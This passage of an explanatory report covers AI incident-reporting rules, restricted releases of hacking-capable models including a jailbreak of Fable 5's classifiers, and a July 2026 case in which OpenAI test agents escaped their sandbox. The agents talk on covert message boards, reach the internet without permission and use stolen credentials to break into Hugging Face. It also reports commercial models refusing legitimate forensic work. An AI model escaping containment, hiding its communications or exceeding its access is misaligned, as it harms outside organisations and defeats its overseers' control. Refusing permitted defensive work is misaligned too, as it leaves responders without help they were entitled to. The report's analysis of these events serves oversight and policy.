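| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
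| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Giving developers more time to report a death than a theft of model weights can make sense. A cyberattack or a power cut can spread while the developer is writing its report, and a quick warning may limit the damage. It's also usually harder to establish that a model contributed to someone's death than that its weights were stolen.

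The first report can be brief. The developer updates it at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, then sends a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Wei and Heim recommend this kind of phased reporting for serious AI incidents because it lets the authorities decide whether to act while the company is still investigating.

The second row of the table is the most important for security incidents. It covers stolen weights even if no one is injured, and it would arguably cover the payroll case if the break-in was serious enough. However, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which is close to attribution. In the payroll case, the model broke in on 3 March and the company identified it on 20 April, so a report on 25 April would have been on time.

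The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55, but can argue about what counts as "undue" delay. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which gives a developer some room to argue that an incident with an unreleased model falls outside Article 55. The American state laws avoid this problem because they apply from the start of training.

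The EU can impose much larger fines. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

### Older rules that also apply

AI developers also have to follow the reporting rules that cover any company, such as data-breach law, which applied to OpenAI's ChatGPT bug in 2023. The EU's GDPR requires a company to notify the authorities within 72 hours and to tell the affected people if the risk to them is high. Every American state also has a breach law. Since January 2026, California's has required companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. Companies must also notify the state's attorney general if the breach affects more than 500 residents.

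State data-breach laws give the best evidence that mandatory reporting can change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. Kesari also found that some states exempted encrypted data, and that companies there didn't report thefts even when the encryption key was stolen too. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. SB 53's injury conditions could give AI developers a similar loophole, because a developer can truthfully classify a theft of model weights as not reportable as long as nobody has traced an injury to it.

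A 2023 rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also requires companies with publicly traded shares to publicly disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety. The rule applies to Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and would apply to a private developer if it listed its shares in the United States.

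The rule could force a listed developer to disclose a theft of its own model weights, which might well be material even if nobody is hurt. It is much less suited to an intrusion by the developer's model, because the SEC defines an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information. If the model broke into a listed payroll firm, the payroll firm might have to report the break-in. The developer would have to report it under this rule only if it also endangered the developer's own systems or information, though the developer might have to tell investors for other reasons, such as the risk of an expensive lawsuit.

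The federal rule for critical infrastructure has the same limitation. In 2022, Congress passed a law that requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. But the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, and later postponed its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. The proposal covers incidents that a company suffers, so it would be more useful for learning about a break-in at an AI developer than about one carried out by the developer's model.

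### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Publicity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Exempt from records requests; anonymised summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
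| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same four kinds | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Exempt from records requests; anonymised summary from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same four kinds | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Anonymised public summary from 2029 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
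| EU AI Act, Article 55, since August 2025 | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No public report required | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU GDPR | Breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority; affected people if the risk is high | No general public notice | Up to 2% of turnover or €10 million |
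| California breach law | Theft of residents' personal data | 30 days from discovery | Residents; attorney general above 500 people | Attorney general posts notices online | Lawsuits for damages |
| SEC rule, listed companies | Material incident affecting the company's own systems | Four business days from finding it material | Investors, through a public filing | Public | SEC enforcement and investor lawsuits |
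| Federal critical-infrastructure law, once CISA's final rule takes effect | Substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Exempt from records requests | Subpoena, then court action |

A developer could owe several of these reports for one event. If a thief copied customer records and model weights from a publicly traded developer, the data-breach deadlines would start running at once, the SEC's would start when the company decided the theft was material, and California's AI law might never require a report. Wei and Heim warn about this kind of fragmentation, citing a count of at least 45 US federal cyber-reporting requirements across 22 agencies. The three AI laws try to limit it by letting a state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted.

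### Near misses

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted the design choices into seven dimensions: the system's purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter stays anonymous, and what happens after a report. The state AI laws differ most from SB 1047 in how close an event must come to causing harm before it has to be reported.

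A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are valuable because they are common, and because an industry trying to prevent its first disaster can learn only from less serious events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, but if they do, a rule limited to major harm would produce fewer than ten reports for every 1,000 incidents.

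There are reasons to keep a compulsory rule narrow. Compulsory systems in other industries also generally cover severe harm, such as deaths in hospitals and aircraft collisions. A lower threshold can leave an agency with too many trivial reports, and a vague one makes evasion easier. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to give the regulator. One manufacturer denied that a problem concerned safety, then recalled the cars for it. The test in SB 1047, whether an incident "demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm", could have led to similar arguments.

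A legislature could cover near misses without a vague test by listing a few specific events, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or a model's unauthorised entry into an outside system, and requiring a report whether or not anyone is hurt. The EU's Code comes close to this with its category for cybersecurity breaches. Of California's four kinds of incident, only a model's deception of its developer can be reportable before any harm occurs, and its condition is the vaguest of the four.

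Other industries usually collect reports of near misses through a separate, voluntary system. The best-known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Pilots and others in aviation send their reports to NASA instead of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use a report to punish the person who sent it.

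SB 53 encourages voluntary reports only about models too small to count as frontier models, and it doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it. Suppose a developer tells the Office of Emergency Services that a model got past a safeguard. If the developer had committed to that safeguard in its framework, the report could help the attorney general prove a separate violation, which carries a penalty of up to another $1 million. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to report only what the law requires.

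The aviation system might not work for AI, though. American railways tried a similar one, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Wei and Heim therefore doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily. The small number of frontier developers adds to the difficulty, because readers may still be able to tell which company an anonymous report came from.

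### Confidentiality

Whether reports should be secret depends on their purpose. Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting to learn how to prevent accidents and reporting to hold someone accountable for them. Few systems manage both, because people who expect punishment keep quiet. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

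The state AI laws awkwardly combine learning from incidents with holding developers accountable, since they exempt reports from records requests but give enforcement to an attorney general who can see them. Secrecy is easy to defend for the first few days, when an attacker might exploit the details, but harder to defend a year later, when the vulnerability has been fixed and secrecy protects only the developer's reputation.

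Learning from incidents also requires somebody to share the lessons. NASA can warn the whole aviation industry about hazards without embarrassing any one airline because it has so many reports to combine. California might receive three reports in a year, and an anonymised summary of three incidents at a handful of companies will either be too vague for rival developers to learn from or specific enough for readers to guess the company. The law also tells the Office of Emergency Services to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

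Reports from the public could show whether developers leave things out of their own reports. Other industries rely on several sources. More than ten systems contributed to the Federal Aviation Administration's records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and an estimated 91% of those collisions reached its database. But consumers rarely report problems to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of people who had reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. The payroll firm would be in an even worse position than those consumers, because it could report the break-in to California only if it already knew that an AI model was responsible.

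## Restricted releases in the first half of 2026

The new state laws require developers to report certain incidents but leave them free to decide whether to release a model. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reserved their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted users. In June, the US government used export controls to cut off access to a model that Anthropic had just released.

A model that can hack is hard to release safely because defenders and attackers want the same help from it. A web browser's maker wants to find the browser's flaws to fix them, while a criminal wants to find them to break in. Both may type the same request, so a model that refuses it to stop the criminal also fails to help the browser maker fix the flaw. Restricted access lets the AI developer offer the model to the browser maker and not the criminal, provided it can tell them apart.

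### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced the model and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks of testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

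Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. The test left out some of the browser's protections, and nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed, so the result doesn't mean that the model could break into any Firefox user's computer.

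The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

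The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, in April. In May, AISI tested a newer version that finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

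### Why Anthropic withheld it, and who received it

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of these abilities, but its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. The assessment did not cover hacking by customers, so by its own reading Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone without breaking the policy. The decision reflects well on the company's judgement, but outsiders could not have relied on the policy to produce it.

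Anthropic instead gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Besides Anthropic, the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview expands to 150 orgs* (2026).

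Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

The partners' first job was to find and fix flaws in their own most basic systems and in widely used open-source software. Starting there made sense because a repair to Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, also protects organisations outside Glasswing once they install the repair.

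For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the flaw's description. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had written it by April.

Anthropic used software to monitor for suspicious requests but did not block them, because legitimate defenders often need to make such requests. Once a partner was in the programme, the main protection was that Anthropic had chosen the partner carefully and could see what it did.

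None of this addressed the risks of using the model inside Anthropic. Staff observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to get out of a closed test computer and send a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky the earlier versions were when it first let staff use them. It warned partners not to use the final model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

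### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards.

Separate AI systems called classifiers checked each Fable 5 conversation. If a request seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity restrictions for Mythos 5. It also began keeping all customers' traffic on both models for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

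This arrangement let millions of people use the model for ordinary work without vetting, but it made the classifiers much more important. A criminal who wanted to use Mythos Preview first had to get into a partner organisation, whereas anyone could open an account for Fable 5 and start looking for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, but AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

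### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 was available for three days before Anthropic had to switch it off. The suspension lasted about 18 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both models; Anthropic cuts off everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
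| 30 June | The department withdraws the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order came in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order did not forbid access by Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

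Officials had apparently wanted a complete shutdown. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had phoned at 1 p.m. that day and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The letter came at about 5:20 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The reason for the order is less clear. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a scheduled White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios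 reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites reports that officials were concerned about unauthorised Chinese access. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Both accounts could be true if the call prompted the evaluation, but officials would then have had only about a day to do it.

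Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It said that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day.

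If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. The officials' concern makes more sense if they saw it as a warning of worse jailbreaks, since Anthropic would not offer the model underlying Fable 5 to the public without safeguards. But all safeguards of this kind can fail in minor ways. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a government that withdrew every model with a minor jailbreak would leave very few on the market.

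Before the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" and mentioned its commitment to work with the government on releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls four days later, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands.

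The public record doesn't show which change mattered more. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, blocking it cannot have improved safety much, and the promises may have mattered more.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

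An executive order of 2 June had just set up a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The suspension made that process seem less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. Anthropic did not object to the government having power to block an unsafe release, but wanted Congress to define that power in a law with a transparent process.

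### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

In April, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme it had started alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Anthropic had picked its first partners, whereas OpenAI let people apply. By May the programme had these levels:

| Access | Who qualifies | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, assessing vulnerabilities, analysing malicious software, testing repairs |
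| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, to find weaknesses |

*OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders* (Tarre, 2026) lists the tasks on the first level. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, according to ToolBrain's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber for Verified Cybersecurity Teams*. OpenAI did not intend the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

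Individuals could prove their identity through an automated check, while organisations that wanted the most permissive models needed OpenAI's approval. From 1 June, individual users of GPT-5.5-Cyber also had to turn on extra protection against account theft.

OpenAI can use an identity check to confirm who someone is, but not what that person intends to do. A security consultant who gave a real name and employer would pass, even if gambling debts gave them a motive to misuse the model. OpenAI therefore kept some restrictions even for verified users. The check still helps, because users who have given their real names have more to lose and are easier to find.

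Anthropic later took a similar approach, opening an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access on 6 October. Security teams could apply, and Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one of the levels.

### When access control fails

People outside Anthropic learned of Mythos before the company was ready to announce it. Human error and a badly configured publishing system made a draft blog post public, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned of coming models whose ability to exploit vulnerabilities would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The leak exposed only a description of the model, and a company usually protects its website far less carefully than its weights. Still, it was awkward for a developer about to ask everyone to trust its control over access.

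Unauthorised use would be more serious, and as with LLaMA, the risk grows with the number of people who have access. If 200 organisations each gave 20 people access, including some who work for outside contractors, an attacker would have 4,000 accounts to try and would need only one careless owner to get in. Anthropic did not block suspicious requests from Mythos Preview's partners, so a stolen account would have given the attacker the model with its fewest restrictions.

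The intruder would not have had the weights, so Anthropic could have cut him off by closing the account. The policy therefore depends as much on how quickly the developer detects an intruder as on whom it admits. An attacker who finds a serious flaw on his first evening can keep exploiting it after losing the account.

### Who gets defended first

The best argument for restricting Mythos Preview is that it gave defenders time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers access to unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. He contrasted this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld because of a much vaguer fear.

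Glasswing's members had a head start of about a month. By 7 May, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly as capable as Mythos. A month is long enough to patch a browser that updates itself, but not a hospital's old scanner. Because OpenAI also restricted its most permissive model, defenders as a group kept an advantage for longer than Glasswing's members did.

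The other main argument is that the developer can reverse a release. In the June suspension, Anthropic withdrew a model from all its customers within hours of the government's order. The same control also let the government cut off defenders who had done nothing wrong, including those in allied countries.

Restriction protects some organisations before others, and unequal budgets widen the gap. Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes, concluded from AISI's tests that defenders must spend more on finding their own flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attack, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's price for partners, depending on the mix of input and output. A bank could afford this every week, but a small town's water company probably couldn't. Anthropic responded to this problem with its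 credits, its donations and the focus on shared software. These help the water company with flaws in Linux, but not with mistakes in its own network.

Restricted releases also raise the question of who should choose the users. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* summarises OpenAI's argument in April that access should depend on objective identity checks rather than arbitrary gatekeeping. Such checks are fairer to a small security firm with no contacts at Anthropic, though OpenAI still wrote the criteria. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's. For a few days in late June, the government decided who could use Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter listed the permitted organisations, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

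A security company with early access to Mythos Preview could offer its customers something that a rival without access could not, and Anthropic gained publicity and future paying customers. François Chollet had called the withholding of GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and it was reasonable to wonder whether this restricted release was one too. The best evidence against this comes from AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, which found that the model was a large step forward, though its results don't show that Anthropic chose the right partners.

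## The Hugging Face intrusion and how it was disclosed, July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but the public did not learn this until August.

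*OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, is the fullest account of OpenAI's side. The models were running as agents, which use software tools to complete long tasks on their own. Their task was ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. An internal research model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public the same month, played a smaller part.

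The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### Warnings before the intrusion

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.

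On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, so it continued.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed an internal software service. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and removed the credentials the agents had shared. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

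Telling JFrog promptly was good practice, but blocking one route did not make the agents less ready to look for another. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the July response did not understand the significance of the message board, even though other responders had identified it eight days earlier.

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand than it looks in hindsight, because a test of hacking ability will set off alarms designed to catch hackers, and the staff on call had correctly identified the source of the activity. The handling of the May sighting is harder to excuse, because an agent that reaches the internet without permission has already crossed the boundary that makes such a test safe.

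OpenAI's investigation also found that agents in training runs had used other people's Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May. On 26 May, the agents used them to create new material on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the May activity to the July intrusion, but its models were already using outsiders' accounts without permission almost two months before OpenAI announced that they had broken into Hugging Face.

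### From one company's notice to the other's

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, a few days after it detected the intrusion. The disclosure reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement.

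Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an autonomous AI system but not which model it used. It suggested that the model could be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both possibilities implied that someone had wanted the attack, but it actually resulted from a developer's own test.

Safeguards on commercial models also slowed Hugging Face's response. To work out what had happened, its staff needed to show a model thousands of real attack commands, but the models they first tried refused much of the work. They then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. Trusted-access programmes were supposed to solve this problem, but OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own only after the intrusion.

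On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, but OpenAI's report gives the date as 17 July. Hugging Face had described an autonomous agent that seemed to be built on a tool for security research. OpenAI had spent part of early July cleaning up after agents in a security test, so someone who knew about both events might have suspected a link. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did so that day.

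At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached stored passwords and keys. OpenAI still saw this as an internal problem.

The two companies identified the source of the intrusion together on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

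Hugging Face therefore held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, while OpenAI held the records that could confirm it. The two companies might have identified the models three days sooner if they had compared technical evidence on 17 July, but a customer asking about its own data has no obvious reason to suggest that.

### Counting the delay

OpenAI published its first notice on 21 July. The table counts the days to that notice from each earlier date.

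| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until OpenAI's public notice |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximate) | An internal team sees unauthorised internet access | 56 |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the evaluation continue | 24 |
| 5 July | Staff investigate the previous night's outage | 16 |
| 11 July | Agents first enter Hugging Face's production systems | 10 |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends | 8 |
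| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 5 |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks about its own data | 4 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects the activity in its own systems | 2 |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its models as the likely intruders and tells Hugging Face | 1 |

The 56-day figure is better evidence of how long OpenAI had to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face than of OpenAI's candour, because in May there was no break-in to disclose. The three early signs came 46, 14 and 6 days before agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems, and stopping the evaluations after any of them might have prevented the intrusion.

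Counted from detection, the delay was only two days, which is very good. OpenAI published before its investigation was complete, and the news was embarrassing. But it may have had little chance of keeping the secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, involved law enforcement and found an OpenAI server name in its evidence. (Whether any law required OpenAI to report is a separate question.)

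Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after the intrusion began. It already knew that someone had broken in, but not who, and until 20 July it had to consider that criminals or a foreign government might hold its credentials and private code. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what its models had done.

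### How the account changed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published its first notice, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The title suggested a joint project, but the text plainly stated that OpenAI's models had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more direct, writing on social media that the company had had "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026: *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

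OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" but gave no date for the intrusion. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the activity in OpenAI's own systems. But Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion first, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect that activity to the intrusion.

Hugging Face published a much more detailed reconstruction on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. That period is about four and a half days, whereas The Decoder gives two and a half. The shorter figure probably leaves out the first two days, which the agents spent preparing elsewhere. OpenAI's chronology puts their first access to data from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July, about two and a half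 days before the last recorded action.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends Hugging Face's first notice, even though the later reconstruction added so much. The company said on 16 July that it was still assessing the effects on customers. Saying what is still unknown is a good standard for an early notice, because customers are left unprotected while a company waits to answer every question, and a company that guesses may have to retract.

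OpenAI added seven points to its notice on 28 July. The most important was about the unnamed model, which it now called an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The original phrase, "pre-release model", had suggested a coming product. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it. (The August report adds that OpenAI found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.)

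OpenAI also reported in the update that, during the intrusion, the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI had also found a few accounts that its models had entered during other evaluations. It didn't name the services but promised to keep notifying their owners.

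OpenAI named JFrog's Artifactory as the software whose flaw had let the agents reach the internet. By then JFrog had issued fixes, and its release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. OpenAI waited for the fix before naming the product. This is the usual order, and it was a good reason to leave the name out of the first notice.

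*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes a clarification about Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. Reuters reported on 28 July that OpenAI's agent had also accessed Modal's systems. On 29 July, Hugging Face clarified that the agent had entered an unsecured application that one of Modal's customers was running on Modal's platform, and that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. The distinction mattered to Modal's other customers, who needed to know whether their own data was at risk.

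The same day, OpenAI announced that outsiders were helping with the investigation. The security company CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done, and METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research would review the models' behaviour.

In a talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a computer security conference, OpenAI staff revealed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July. The earlier notices had described an accident during one test and had not disclosed this longer pattern of behaviour. The staff also explained how OpenAI's call to Hugging Face had revealed the connection.

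The report of 26 August gives dates for OpenAI's missed opportunities, including the alert after which the evaluation continued. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a companion post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have". With "could have", OpenAI admitted only that an earlier response was possible. "Should have" is an admission that it made a mistake, which the facts support.

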